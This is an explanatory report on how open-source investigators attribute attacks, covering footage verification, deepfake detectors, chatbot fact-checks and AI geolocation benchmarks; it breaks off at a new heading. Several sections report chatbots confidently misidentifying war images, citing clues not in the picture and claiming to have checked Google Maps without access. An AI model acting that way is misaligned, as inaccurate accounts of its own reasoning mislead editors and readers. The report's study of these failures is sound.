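# AI-Assisted Open-Source Attribution of Attacks and the Risk of Confident Misattribution

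## What attributing an attack involves

Attributing an attack means reaching a reasoned finding about who carried it out. The finding states whether it identifies the weapon, the force that fired it, or the person who gave the order. Intelligence services used to do most of this work in private. Since about 2011, journalists, human rights groups and international inspectors have done a good deal of it with open-source material, meaning anything the public can obtain, such as posted videos, satellite images, flight data and photographs of debris. Software now sorts a growing part of that material and draws some of the inferences. A misattribution is a finding that names the wrong party, and it is confident when the investigators state more certainty than their evidence supports. A government that believes a confident misattribution may bomb people who had nothing to do with the attack.

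An invented case illustrates the difficulty. At 9:10 one evening, an explosion wrecks a clinic in a town a few kilometres behind a front line. Three residents post videos. One shows a streak of light and then a flash, another shows the fire, and the third, filmed the next morning, shows a man holding up a bent metal fin. By noon, the two warring governments have blamed each other, one alleging an airstrike and the other a rocket that fell short.

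### Six questions in one

Before asking who carried out an attack, an investigator has to establish whether it happened. If videos appear to show an explosion at a clinic, the investigator first checks whether something exploded there or the videos come from another town or another year. If they are genuine, the next step is to determine exactly where the blast happened (geolocation) and when (chronolocation). Each has its own methods and tests.

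Even if all of that goes well, the weapon is still unidentified. The fin might identify it, if its shape and markings match a known missile and if it really came from the clinic, but the video shows it in a man's hand, not in the crater. Armies sell, copy and capture missiles, so if both sides own that model, the investigator also needs a direction of flight or an aircraft track to establish who fired it. That still leaves the officer who gave the order unidentified, and even a name wouldn't establish whether he meant to hit the clinic, meant to hit a depot across the road, or passed on coordinates with a typing error.

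Real investigations stall at these same points. In 2019 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) set up an Investigation and Identification Team to establish who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. In its first report, OPCW (2020), the team found reasonable grounds to believe that an Su-22 jet of the Syrian air force's 50th Brigade took off from Shayrat airbase on 24 March 2017 and dropped an M4000 bomb filled with sarin on the town of Ltamenah, and that a jet of the same brigade did so again six days later. The team also reasoned that operations of this kind happen only on orders from the top of the armed forces. But it reported that it could not establish the specific chain of command to the certainty it required.

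The inquiry into Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 stopped at a similar point. A Russian Buk anti-aircraft missile brought the airliner down over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing 298 people, and investigators traced the launch to an agricultural field. They had weaker evidence about who was responsible higher up. According to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *JIT MH17* (2023), the Joint Investigation Team found "strong indications" that the Russian president decided on supplying the launcher to the separatists, but the evidence about the people involved was not concrete enough for new prosecutions.

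Intent is harder still to establish, because a single strike seldom reveals it. Malachy Browne, who co-founded the visual investigations team at the *New York Times*, told the Reuters Institute that in 2019 he saw a Red Crescent post reporting that airstrikes had hit a hospital, medical facility or ambulance in Syria once every 29 hours over five weeks. Any one of those strikes might have been a mistake, but the rate suggested a pattern of targeting, so the team began a long investigation.

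Fact-finders often leave it to others to decide whether an attack was also a crime. The OPCW defines a "perpetrator" as anyone directly or indirectly involved in the use of a chemical weapon, including organisers and sponsors as well as the pilot, but it does not assign criminal guilt. UN commissions of inquiry have a wider remit. In *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions* (2015), the UN human rights office (OHCHR) tells them to work out what happened, then whether it broke the law, and also which entities or individuals were responsible.

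### Who does the work

Open-source investigation developed around the time of the Arab Spring. Browne was then at Storyful, a Dublin company that in late 2010 and early 2011 began verifying the large volume of phone footage from Tunisia, Egypt, Libya, Yemen and Syria for newsrooms. The war in Syria soon made reporting on the ground too dangerous, and remote investigation took its place. Eliot Higgins, then a blogger, identified cluster munitions and improvised "barrel bombs" from images that Syrians had posted, as the Reuters Institute's *Eliot Higgins* recounts. In 2014 he launched Bellingcat, a site meant partly to teach readers to do the same. Browne moved to the *Times* in 2016. The *Washington Post*, the BBC, *Le Monde* and others have since built their own teams.

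Higgins told Garnett, in *We aren't telling you what we think*, that Bellingcat had drawn interest from official bodies, including the MH17 investigators, the International Criminal Court and parts of the United Nations. War crimes investigators often cannot reach the scene in time, and OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022) is a practical guide to using online material in such cases. Many journalists and civil society groups now prefer the term "open-source investigations" to the familiar "OSINT" (open-source intelligence) because, as Di Salvo (2026) explains in *Turning OSINV inside the machine*, the older term sounds military.

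These groups work in different ways. A newsroom team can put questions to ministries and find witnesses quickly. Bellingcat publishes its steps so that others can repeat them. Forensic Architecture, a research group in London, builds three-dimensional models of a scene and fits the footage into them, while Human Rights Watch has researchers who interview survivors. Airwars, a watchdog that records civilian harm, collects every public claim about an incident, mostly in the local language. In June 2026 it released findings on 1,000 incidents across 14 countries from the 40-day Iran war. Its staff collect claims separately from judging them. According to its *Source Library Explanatory Note* (2026), Airwars names no attacker for an incident that staff have only "researched", and names one for an "assessed" incident only after at least three rounds of review.

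International inspectors get physical evidence and a documented chain of custody, but this takes a long time. In its fifth report, on a chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita in Syria on 1 October 2016, OPCW (2026) drew on more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements, data from 13 samples, and the gas cylinder itself, which the OPCW had held since April 2017. The finding came more than nine years after the attack. The team cannot compel anyone to hand over information, and Syria let it into the country for an investigation only after the former president fled in December 2024. The finding reached further up the chain of command than the one on Ltamenah. The report places the helicopter under the control of the Tiger Forces formation and identifies its commander, a colonel whose name is redacted in the published version.

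Intelligence services may never get hold of the fin, but they may have intercepted calls, radar tracks and infrared detections of a launch, none of which will turn up on social media. Outsiders usually get a summary they cannot check.

Having more investigators does not guarantee agreement. After an explosion at the al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City in October 2023, major newsrooms and independent groups published visual investigations, some of which contradicted one another, and corrections followed, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can’t Trust Our Eyes* (2026).

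### How sure is sure enough

Attributing an attack can involve three standards of proof. Criminal convictions require proof "beyond reasonable doubt", whereas the aims of fact-finding missions vary with their mandates, as Aksenova and Bergsmo point out. "Balance of probabilities" means that a claim is more likely true than not. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard. The OPCW's version requires a sufficient and reliable body of information, consistent with the other information investigators have, on which an ordinarily prudent person could reasonably believe that someone was involved. The International Criminal Court applies the same phrase when it decides whether to issue an arrest warrant. A finding on reasonable grounds therefore meets roughly the standard for an arrest, which is far below the standard for a conviction.

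A prudent person could reasonably suspect each of two rivals, so the "reasonable grounds" standard alone does not require an investigator to rule anyone out. The Ltamenah team did more than the standard requires. It considered several hypotheses and reported its conclusions as the only ones that could reasonably be reached from all its information. Readers of any attribution should look for a similar statement, because "reasonable grounds" does not imply that the alternatives were ruled out.

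OHCHR reports that UN commissions have mostly used the standard of reasonable grounds or the similar "reasonable suspicion", and less often the balance of probabilities. It lets the choice depend on what information a commission can get, and asks each one to state and explain its standard. The labels are applied a bit loosely. OHCHR lists the 2010 UN mission on Israel's raid on an aid flotilla under balance of probabilities, but the mission's members wrote that they had to have "felt sure of their conclusions" on the evidence, which sounds much closer to a criminal court's standard.

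Whatever the standard, the guidance calls for corroboration, ideally from two further sources that are independent and reliable, though one can be enough when the original source is good. Independence matters most. Three neighbours who filmed the same flash from different windows count as three sources. News sites that all quote one ministry count as a single source, however many there are.

Journalists have no common standard for attributing attacks, but Airwars publishes a scale. Its *Methodology note* (2023) on Gaza classes a strike as "declared" when a belligerent accepts responsibility and "likely" when at least two sources explicitly attribute it to the same side. A strike is "contested" when sources disagree or none names an attacker, and a lone accusation is a "single source claim". "Likely" measures agreement among reports, not probability, and a strike can be rated "likely" without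 anyone having examined a fragment. Airwars adds that people in Gaza seldom name Israeli forces explicitly, because the bombing is so intense that they take it for granted. That assumption is sensible, but it will be wrong in the unusual cases where attribution is hardest, such as a misfired rocket.

### What the machines do

Machine analysis covers any step in which software infers something, rather than just storing or displaying data. The simplest tool is a classifier, which is trained on thousands of labelled examples and then gives each new one a label and a score. The labels might be "missile fin" and "scrap metal", or "smoke" and "cloud". A classifier can only choose among the labels it has, so unless those include "none of these", it will give a familiar label to a fin from a weapon that wasn't in its training examples.

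A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in sentences, so an investigator can give it the photograph of the fin and ask what the object is and why. This flexibility is useful, but it also lets the investigator's assumptions influence the answer. For example, the question "which Russian missile is this" assumes that the object is a Russian missile.

Language models are suited to inquiries as large as the one into Kafr Zeita, which had more than 980 gigabytes of files. They can translate testimony, build a timeline and find where witnesses disagree. But their summaries can also merge two witnesses into one, drop a "possibly" or include a claim that no file supports, and still read just as well.

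A physical simulation uses the laws of motion, blast or gas dispersal. The analyst assumes a weapon, a speed and an angle, computes the damage and compares it with the damage in the photographs. A good match shows that the assumed attack could have caused the damage. It doesn't exclude a different weapon at a different angle unless someone simulates that case too. The OPCW lists computer modelling as one item among many, alongside chemical analysis, satellite imagery and interviews, which seems appropriate.

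A yes-or-no test has a miss rate, which is the share of real cases it passes over, and a false-alarm rate, which is the share of negative cases it wrongly flags. If analysts run a classifier over 10,000 posted images to find remnants of one missile, and 20 of the images really show one, a miss rate of 10 per cent loses 2 of the 20. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent applies to the other 9,980 images and yields about 100 wrong hits. The classifier therefore flags roughly 118 images, of which 18, or about 15 per cent, are genuine.

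This classifier is right about 99 per cent of the time, but most of its hits are wrong. It is still excellent for searching, because a person can look through 118 images in an afternoon. A hit on its own is poor evidence that a particular image shows the missile. How far a result should shift an investigator's view depends on both error rates and on what else is known. The published rates also hold only for material like the developers' test data, and a dark, compressed clip that has passed through three messaging apps may be nothing like it.

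Suppose an editor covering the clinic attack gives an AI model the three videos and the two government statements and asks who did it. Within a minute the model writes four tidy paragraphs naming a probable culprit. It may have helped, say by matching the fin to a missile that nobody in the newsroom had heard of, and the editor can check that match against a catalogue. But the evidence is still three videos, one fin and statements from two governments with an interest in the answer. The central problem with machine analysis in this field is that it produces faster, more fluent answers that are not necessarily better supported.

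The model's fluency does harm by running several of the six questions together. "The fin resembles that of a missile in the northern air force's inventory, so the strike was most likely northern" reads as a single thought, but it depends on the identification being right, on the fin having come from the clinic, and on the southern army having none of those missiles. The videos are relevant to the first of these at most. The model's speed matters because the demand for a name is greatest in the first hours, when there is least evidence. It doesn't help the editor much to get the same reply from a second model shown the same photograph, because the two models are not independent sources. If the man picked up the fin in a field two villages away, both will be wrong about the clinic.

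## Checking whether footage is real

The three clinic clips reached the editor through social media, so they are copies of copies, and nobody in the newsroom knows who filmed them. Checking them takes six steps. The order matters because the early steps take little effort and can settle a case, while the detection software at the end seldom does.

### Before the software

An investigator first saves each clip, because posts disappear, and records the web address, the account name and the time of the download. The investigator also computes a hash, a short string of characters derived from every bit of the file. Changing one pixel produces a completely different hash, so a court or a rival newsroom can recompute it years later to check whether the file has changed since the download. The hash does not show what happened to the clip before then.

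The next step is to find the earliest copy, because reposts lose quality and context. Working back through the upload times may lead to the person who filmed, who may still have the original file and can say where they stood. Upload times can also rule a clip out. If one of the clinic clips was already online at 8:50, it can't show an explosion at 9:10.

The third step is to look for reuse. The investigator runs several frames through a reverse-image search, which finds matching pictures on the web. Speed matters because, according to Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch* on the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, old videos swamp a breaking story after about 30 minutes, and that time is shrinking. During the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, PolitiFact found that X users had passed off a 2015 chemical warehouse explosion in Tianjin,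 China, as war footage. A reverse-image search also showed that a photo of soldiers supposedly capturing towns in northern Israel was a 2023 Reuters picture of Hezbollah members on exercise. Finding no match is weaker evidence than finding one, because search engines don't index everything, and cropping or mirroring a clip can prevent a match.

Fourth, the investigator checks whether the clip is internally consistent. Shadows should all fall in a consistent direction, and a camera two kilometres from the clinic should record the bang about six seconds after the flash. Odd details need care because real footage often contains them too. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family when Bluesky users accused him of being an AI creation. They pointed to the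 garbled English embroidered on his blanket, but such text is common on mass-produced textiles.

The fifth step is to find independent views of the same event. If a second resident filmed the fire from the other side of the street, their clip should show the smoke leaning the opposite way. Forging four views that agree, posted by people with no connection to one another, is much harder than forging one. The views have to match in the event itself as well as the setting, because a fake can be built from a real image. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) made thousands of fakes by giving video generators the first frame of a real crisis clip and a written description. A forger could do the same with a genuine photograph of the clinic and get a video in which every wall and street sign is right but the missile is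 invented.

Recycled footage and AI-generated footage need different checks. The Tianjin video is a real recording with a false caption, so even a perfect detector of synthetic media would pass it, but finding an older copy immediately shows that the caption is false. A wholly generated clip has no older copy, so a reverse-image search finds nothing, just as it would for a genuine clip posted five minutes ago. For generated clips, it helps to look for footage from a second camera and for contradictions within the clip, and detection software might add something.

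### What detectors look for

*Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 detectors and sorts them into four families. The first looks for traces in the fine detail of a frame. Generators typically build a picture by enlarging a small version and removing noise from it, which leaves faint traces that a lens would not produce. The second feeds single frames to a large general-purpose image model and trains a small classifier on the output. The third measures how the picture changes from one frame to the next, since generated motion can be subtly wrong. The fourth consists of detectors built on vision-language models, most of which explain their verdicts in words.

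Reposting hurts the first family of detectors most, because platforms compress every upload by discarding fine detail that viewers won't miss, and those detectors rely on that detail. Liu and colleagues simulated reposting by putting the same videos through chains of re-encoding, with settings copied from WhatsApp, TikTok, X, Instagram and two Chinese platforms. They scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real clip. Random guessing gives 0.5. WaveRep, which looks for fine-detail traces, started at 0.93 and fell close to 0.5 within five re-encodings. By then the compression had erased the generator's traces and left its own on real and fake frames alike. D3, which measures motion, was robust to reposting but weak throughout, staying near 0.69 however often the clip was reposted.

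Detectors are also less reliable on footage from unfamiliar generators, because they learn from examples and a new generator leaves different traces, or fewer. Skyra-RL, a detector built on a vision-language model, fell from 0.74 to 0.63 on the newer videos even before compression. For still images, Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Brought a Gun to a Knife Fight* that up-to-date general-purpose image models beat specialised detectors on pictures from the wild. But these models did much worse on pictures made after their training data ended. Zhou and colleagues suspect the earlier success came from exposure to similar AI images during training.

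Some apparent skill at detecting fakes also comes from shortcuts. Liang and colleagues found that versions of Skyra relied on the timestamps supplied with the frames. When they replaced the timestamps with plain frame numbers, balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on real and fake clips) fell to about 55 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

### How well they do

Published accuracy figures for detectors used to look excellent, but *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) gave an early warning that they didn't carry over to the internet. It used 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had circulated or submitted to detection platforms in 2024. Compared with earlier benchmarks, the AUC of the best open-source detectors fell by 50 per cent on video, 48 per cent on audio and 45 per cent on images. Commercial systems did better, but none reached 90 per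 cent accuracy, as *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes, and human forensic analysts still outperformed them. Generators have improved so much since then that these figures are now mostly of historical interest.

In *Fit for Purpose?* (September 2025), Lin, Lin and colleagues tested commercial tools, academic detectors and chatbots on 232 images and 173 videos from real political incidents. The best commercial tool for images, Reality Defender, was 93.5 per cent accurate, while the best for video was 77 per cent accurate. All three commercial video tools were less accurate than a rule that calls everything fake, which does well on a collection made up mostly of fakes.

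The 2026 evaluations used clips closer to war footage, and detectors did worse on them. Liang and colleagues collected 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies and used nine generators to make 16,056 fakes from them. Seven conventional detectors with published AUCs of 67.6 to 98.6 per cent had an average AUC of between 43.9 and 57.3 per cent on the new clips, depending on the generator. The strongest general-purpose model in the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a balanced accuracy of about 63 per cent. Liang and colleagues then simulated what happens to a clip online by transcoding it, halving its resolution, lowering its frame rate and adding a news-style badge. Detectors that their makers had fine-tuned for this task caught 46 per cent of the fakes before this treatment and 1.4 per cent after it. They caught 29.9 per cent after transcoding alone and 14 per cent after transcoding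 and adding the badge.

Liu and colleagues used a stricter test that suits attribution better. They measured how many fakes a detector catches when it may wrongly flag only 1 per cent of real clips. Their 10,000 videos included crime, disaster and war footage, and all had gone through the simulated reposting. No detector caught more than 15 per cent of the fakes. Ordinary phone footage also set off false alarms. When a real clip showed hunting autofocus, sensor noise or similar camera faults, D3's false-alarm rate at its standard setting rose by 39 percentage points. Two leading detectors based on vision-language models instead missed far more fakes when the scene showed war, crime or disaster, which is a serious weakness for anyone investigating airstrikes. Liu and colleagues think this happens because real video of such events is shaky, chaotic and low-quality, so a fake with the same flaws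 seems plausible.

People are not good at telling real footage from fake either. Liu and colleagues showed 22 clips to 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists, who got 54.7 per cent right, about what they would have scored by calling every clip fake. The specialists did no better than the students. In the study by Liang and colleagues, 20 reviewers recognised about 60 per cent of the generated clips, but 633 of those clips fooled five reviewers in a row.

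However, *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) presents a newer detector whose average AUC stayed above 92 per cent even after fairly strong compression. This would be an advance if it holds up in the field, but the test re-encoded each video with a single standard codec, whereas a clip from a war zone may have passed through several apps before anyone checks it. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), which tested 17 detection methods on still images, including war scenes, found notable drops in performance once the images had been sent online or re-digitised, for example by photographing a screen.

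### What a flag is worth

Suppose 1,000 clips circulate after an attack and 50 of them are fake. A detector that catches 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 10 per cent of real clips would flag 45 of the fakes and 95 of the 950 real clips. Only 32 per cent of the 140 flagged clips would be fake. The search for missile remnants also produced mostly wrong hits because its target was rare.

How often a detector's flags are right depends heavily on the share of clips that are fake. If 500 of the 1,000 clips were fake, the same detector would flag 450 fakes and 50 real clips, and 90 per cent of its flags would be right. In the first hours after an attack, nobody knows that share, so nobody can say precisely how likely a flagged clip is to be fake.

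No detector that Liu and colleagues tested comes close to catching 90 per cent of fakes at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. If 50 of 1,000 clips were fake, WaveRep, set to flag 1 per cent of real clips, would flag about 7 fakes and about 10 real clips. It would miss the other 43 fakes, so a clip that passes would have a 4.4 per cent chance of being fake, against 5 per cent before the test. A result of "no AI detected" is therefore almost no evidence that a clip is genuine. On the same clips, D3 at its standard setting would catch 37 fakes but also flag about 417 real clips. A flag from either tool is a reason to repeat the first five steps on a clip, but it can't replace them.

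### Signed records and watermarks

Another way to check footage is to look for proof of origin attached by the camera. The main standard for this is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and its labels are called Content Credentials. When someone takes a picture, the device or app writes a record that contains a hash of the image and might include details such as the time and camera model. It then signs the record with a private cryptographic key. Editing software that follows the standard adds its own signed entry for each change. Anyone can later check the signatures against the maker's certificate. If the image was altered without the change being recorded, the hash no longer matches.

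War footage rarely carries such a record. The witness needs a phone or app that signs footage, and platforms often strip the record on upload, as Alimardani and Rigot complain. The record can also endanger the person filming. During the crackdown on protesters in Iran in January 2026, guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained people who had protest footage. Contacts in Shiraz photographed blood on a pavement with the lens pointed only at the ground, because raising the phone any higher risked someone noticing. A witness in that position would not want to carry a file that records which device made it and when. Alimardani and Rigot favour apps such as ProofMode and Tella, which let witnesses encrypt footage and control the identifying data attached to it.

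Even an intact record establishes only the history of a file, so a signed video of a strike in one town remains a genuine signed video when someone reposts it with the name of another. Lin and colleagues worry that users who get used to labels may come to trust anything that lacks a warning. For conflict footage, the opposite mistake of distrusting a clip because it has no signature seems just as likely. Genuine clips from a war normally have no signature, so its absence should not count against them.

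Watermarks label the fakes rather than the real footage. OpenAI's video generator Sora put a moving logo on its output, but soon after launch several companies offered free tools to remove it. Google's SynthID is an invisible watermark designed to survive cropping and similar edits, but it only identifies content from Google's own systems.

### Asking a chatbot

Many people skip these checks and ask a chatbot. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), a study by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examined how Grok, the chatbot built into X, handled such requests during the June 2025 war. Users can call Grok into any thread by tagging it. The researchers collected the roughly 450,000 posts that Grok published between 12 and 15 June and used another language model to pick out nearly 130,000 about the conflict. Nearly half of these dealt with misinformation and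 verification.

An AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, drew more than 6.8 million views on X. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and got 312 replies, which contradicted one another, sometimes within the same minute. Before other users attached a correction to the post (a community note), 31 per cent of the replies wrongly authenticated the video as damage in Tel Aviv. Others placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and some quoted lettering that was not in the picture. The human correction improved Grok's replies, which cited it 67 times, though some still described the video as real. Grok was more consistent when there was no new information to find. When users asked about a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli asset, it replied consistently, across more than 170 posts, that it could not verify the claim.

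Later tests of better models found much the same weakness. In January 2026, Chomnalez and Marchl made 20 Sora videos of false news stories for the news-rating company NewsGuard (*AI Fools Itself*, 2026). They removed the watermarks and asked three chatbots two questions about each video. Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated in 95 per cent of tries, ChatGPT in 92.5 per cent and Gemini in 78 per cent. With the watermarks left on, the failure rates were 30, 7.5 and zero per cent. Grok attributed one watermarked video to "Sora News", which does not exist. OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated, but ChatGPT's replies mentioned this in only 2.5 per cent of tests.

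From February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini neutrally worded questions just before publishing its own articles, and logged 39 major errors in five months. Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral as real. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake, labelling real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and repeated it after Full Fact published the correct answer.

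Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when it retested them. OpenAI noted that some prompts contained links to posts instead of the images. Both points are fair, and Full Fact didn't say how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate. The trial does show that a leading chatbot can give a confident but wrong answer about a war image at the time people need it.

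Chatbots do better with written claims than with footage. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 questions, written with NewsGuard, about false stories from China, Iran and Russia. This is probably because people had already written about those stories. A new clip has no such coverage, so the chatbot has to judge the image itself or rely on reports of something similar. In June 2025, Grok accepted a fake video of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv as real and cited genuine reports on the strikes from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Web search also carries a risk, because propagandists can plant text for chatbots to find.

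### Fakes, and real footage called fake

Fabricated images served every side in the 2026 Iran war, though some seem not to have advanced anyone's war aims. *Countering Misinformation* (2026), by ASL19, a group that works on internet freedom in Iran, records an AI-generated video of supporters pledging allegiance to Mojtaba Khamenei around a life-size cardboard cutout. Grok gave inconsistent answers when asked whether the video was real. Full Fact's *Video of people collecting iPhone boxes in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) covers a widely shared AI clip of people gathering phones after a supposed shipwreck. States can also fabricate evidence, including satellite images that look official. Alimardani and Rigot cite journalists and fact-checkers who called the volume of AI content about this war unprecedented.

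A fake image can discredit the true story it illustrates. In April 2026 Eyal Yakoby, a pro-Israel commentator, posted an AI-generated image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran and presented it as showing the real massacres of protesters that January. Fact-checkers at BBC Verify and Full Fact exposed the fake, and Alimardani and Rigot argue that the episode gave the Iranian government a known forgery it could use to dismiss all the genuine documentation.

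Legal scholars foresaw something like this in 2018 and named it the "liar's dividend", meaning that once convincing fakes exist, people can dismiss real evidence as fake. Falsely claiming that real footage is AI-generated is easy, and some people will readily believe it. In Liang and colleagues' study, reviewers judged real crisis clips to be "generated" 22.8 per cent of the time.

After the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated, but later verification confirmed that it was authentic. Gemini and Grok reportedly added to the confusion by identifying it as disaster imagery from Turkey or Indonesia (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1493*). The previous summer, social media users had relied on Grok's mistaken replies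 to claim that an Associated Press photograph of a girl pleading for food in Gaza showed refugees in Iraq in 2014, according to *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* (Dirga, 2025). When the Tow Center at Columbia University gave seven chatbots ten agency news photographs in 2025, all seven failed to identify the pictures' provenance correctly (AFP, 2025).

People who distrust a source can also mistake its real footage for AI-generated footage. In May 2025 a video showed Palestinians cheering as they queued at an aid site in Rafah run by the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, a group backed by the US and Israel. Many viewers called it AI-generated, but Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, found no sign of that. Alimardani and Rigot still regard the video as propaganda, because its framing suggested that Palestinians welcomed the operation.

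The most deliberate case they describe began with a real photograph of an injured man at al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. In April 2024, unknown people used AI to give him a third leg, then circulated the result as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. A detector would have been right to flag the altered picture, but a viewer who stopped there would have concluded that the injured man did not exist. Tal Hagin, an open-source investigator, traced the image to the original, but the doctored version stayed in circulation.

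## Fixing the place and the time

A genuine video may still have been filmed in the wrong place or at the wrong time. The video of the man with the bent fin bears on the clinic only if it was filmed nearby on the morning after the explosion. Investigators use geolocation to check the place and chronolocation to check the time. Both methods give estimates with a margin of error, which is often more important than the estimate itself.

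### From a region to a camera position

A human investigator geolocates a clip by working from large areas down to small ones. Shop signs, number plates, roof shapes and the colour of the soil narrow the region, and a caption may name a town to check. The investigator then lists what the frame shows from left to right, perhaps a minaret, a water tower on four legs and a road that bends away behind a row of flat roofs. Each of these is common, so the investigator searches the satellite map for the arrangement, such as a tower a couple of hundred metres north of a mosque with a bend in the road between them. *Thinking with Map* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how people propose several places and check each one on a map in turn.

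Once a candidate location looks right, the investigator can find the camera position from landmarks that line up. If the water tower appears directly behind the minaret, the camera stood on the straight line through both. Another pair of aligned objects gives a second line, and the camera stood where the two lines cross. Finally, the investigator checks the field of view. The objects at the left and right edges of the frame mark out a wedge on the map, and everything tall inside that wedge should appear in the clip unless something nearer hides it. This is the most valuable step because it can prove the candidate wrong. If the map shows a five-storey block in the middle of the wedge and the clip shows open sky there, either the block was built or demolished between the dates of the map and the clip, or the investigator has the wrong place.

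All this locates the camera, not the explosion. The clip with the streak and the flash gives a line from the camera toward the flash, which could be anywhere along it. A clip filmed from a different position gives a second line, and the flash is where the two cross. If one line is off by a single degree, the crossing point moves by about 35 metres for a flash two kilometres from that camera, and by much more if the lines meet at a narrow angle.

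### Where a model helps

Locating an image is slowest at the start, when there is no caption or legible sign. Because the work takes so much time, Bellingcat's *Can AI Chatbots Be Used for Geolocation?* examined whether chatbots could help. By April 2025, Eliot Higgins thought the newest models had improved dramatically since 2023 at both geolocation and chronolocation. Willison (2025) quotes him comparing the change to "the difference between a hand whisk and an electric whisk" and adding that someone still has to check the result.

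Bellingcat has run formal comparisons since then. OpenAI's o4-mini-high won the June 2025 round. In August 2025 Bellingcat found that Google's AI Mode, a search tool, had overtaken it and every other GPT model, and AI Mode was the only one to recognise a photo from the Dutch town of Noordwijk. *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026) reports the October 2026 round, which made the task harder by giving each model 52 photos that nobody had published online and asking for a single pair of coordinates for each. Several models placed at least 10 photos within one kilometre, and the best placed more than half within 25 kilometres. Anthropic's Opus and Fable and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The photos and rules changed between rounds, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but Postma and Ramalho found a marked improvement even though the photos were harder.

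Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports similar results from a much larger test. Anthropic showed models 6,000 geotagged Flickr photos with the tags hidden and gave them no search or other tools. The best model, Mythos Preview, had a median error of 37 kilometres and placed 23.7 per cent of the photos within one kilometre of their true location. The median error was 181 kilometres for Opus 5 and 385 kilometres for the open-weight Kimi K3. Because old Flickr photos may be in the training data, Anthropic also tested pictures taken after the models' knowledge cutoffs, and the results had a similar distribution.

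Anthropic concluded that the best models are "approaching superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos" by comparing them with the top players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which people guess where a Street View scene is. Those players have a median error of 151 kilometres. The comparison is weak. The 151-kilometre figure comes from *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023), which tested its own model in 458 live matches. Rounds in those matches get harder as the game goes on, which increases everyone's error, whereas Anthropic removed photos that were impossible to place. The human players did have the advantage of moving around the scene, while the models got one still frame. Nobody knows the combined effect of these differences, and Anthropic itself calls the figure a proxy.

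Other comparisons favour human experts. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let models move through 42 scenes from GeoGuessr World Cup finals. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, earned a score equivalent to an error of 207 kilometres, while the better of the two finalists in each round earned one equivalent to 70 kilometres. The conditions weren't matched here either. The players had one minute and a map to click on, while the models had up to 40 steps and no map, and taking the better of two human guesses favours the humans. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared experts with somewhat older models on identifying the country alone. The reigning world champion was correct 97 per cent of the time, the best model 91 per cent and another expert 90 per cent.

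For attribution, how models go wrong matters more than which model is most accurate. Anthropic describes a photo of a pub that Mythos 5 correctly placed in Cape Town. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 fixated on a more famous pub of the same name in New Zealand, and Opus finally chose Melbourne. A bias towards better-known places is dangerous in a war, because those places are usually the ones already in the headlines. *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), a test by fact-checkers at the Chinese news outlet The Paper, points to a related problem. Once a model has the wrong candidate, web search easily keeps supplying material that supports it.

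Models' explanations of their own reasoning are also unreliable. Talreja and colleagues found that models tended to name a place and then produce clues to justify it, some of which were not in the picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro read faint Cyrillic letters on a blurry bus stop, named a village in Ukraine, and wrote that a search on Google Maps confirmed the exact spot, though it had no access to Google Maps. The country was right, so a hurried editor might accept the rest.

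An investigator would also like a model to say when it can't place a scene, but the game's scoring discourages this. Any guess earns some points, while Mao and colleagues score "I do not know" as zero. GPT-5.2 looked weak in their test mostly because it often declined to answer. On the non-championship scenes it did answer, it averaged more points than GPT-5.4, which answered every time, though GPT-5.2 may have picked the easier scenes. In a newsroom, naming the wrong town can do much more harm than a refusal, which means an afternoon of manual searching.

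### The last 500 metres

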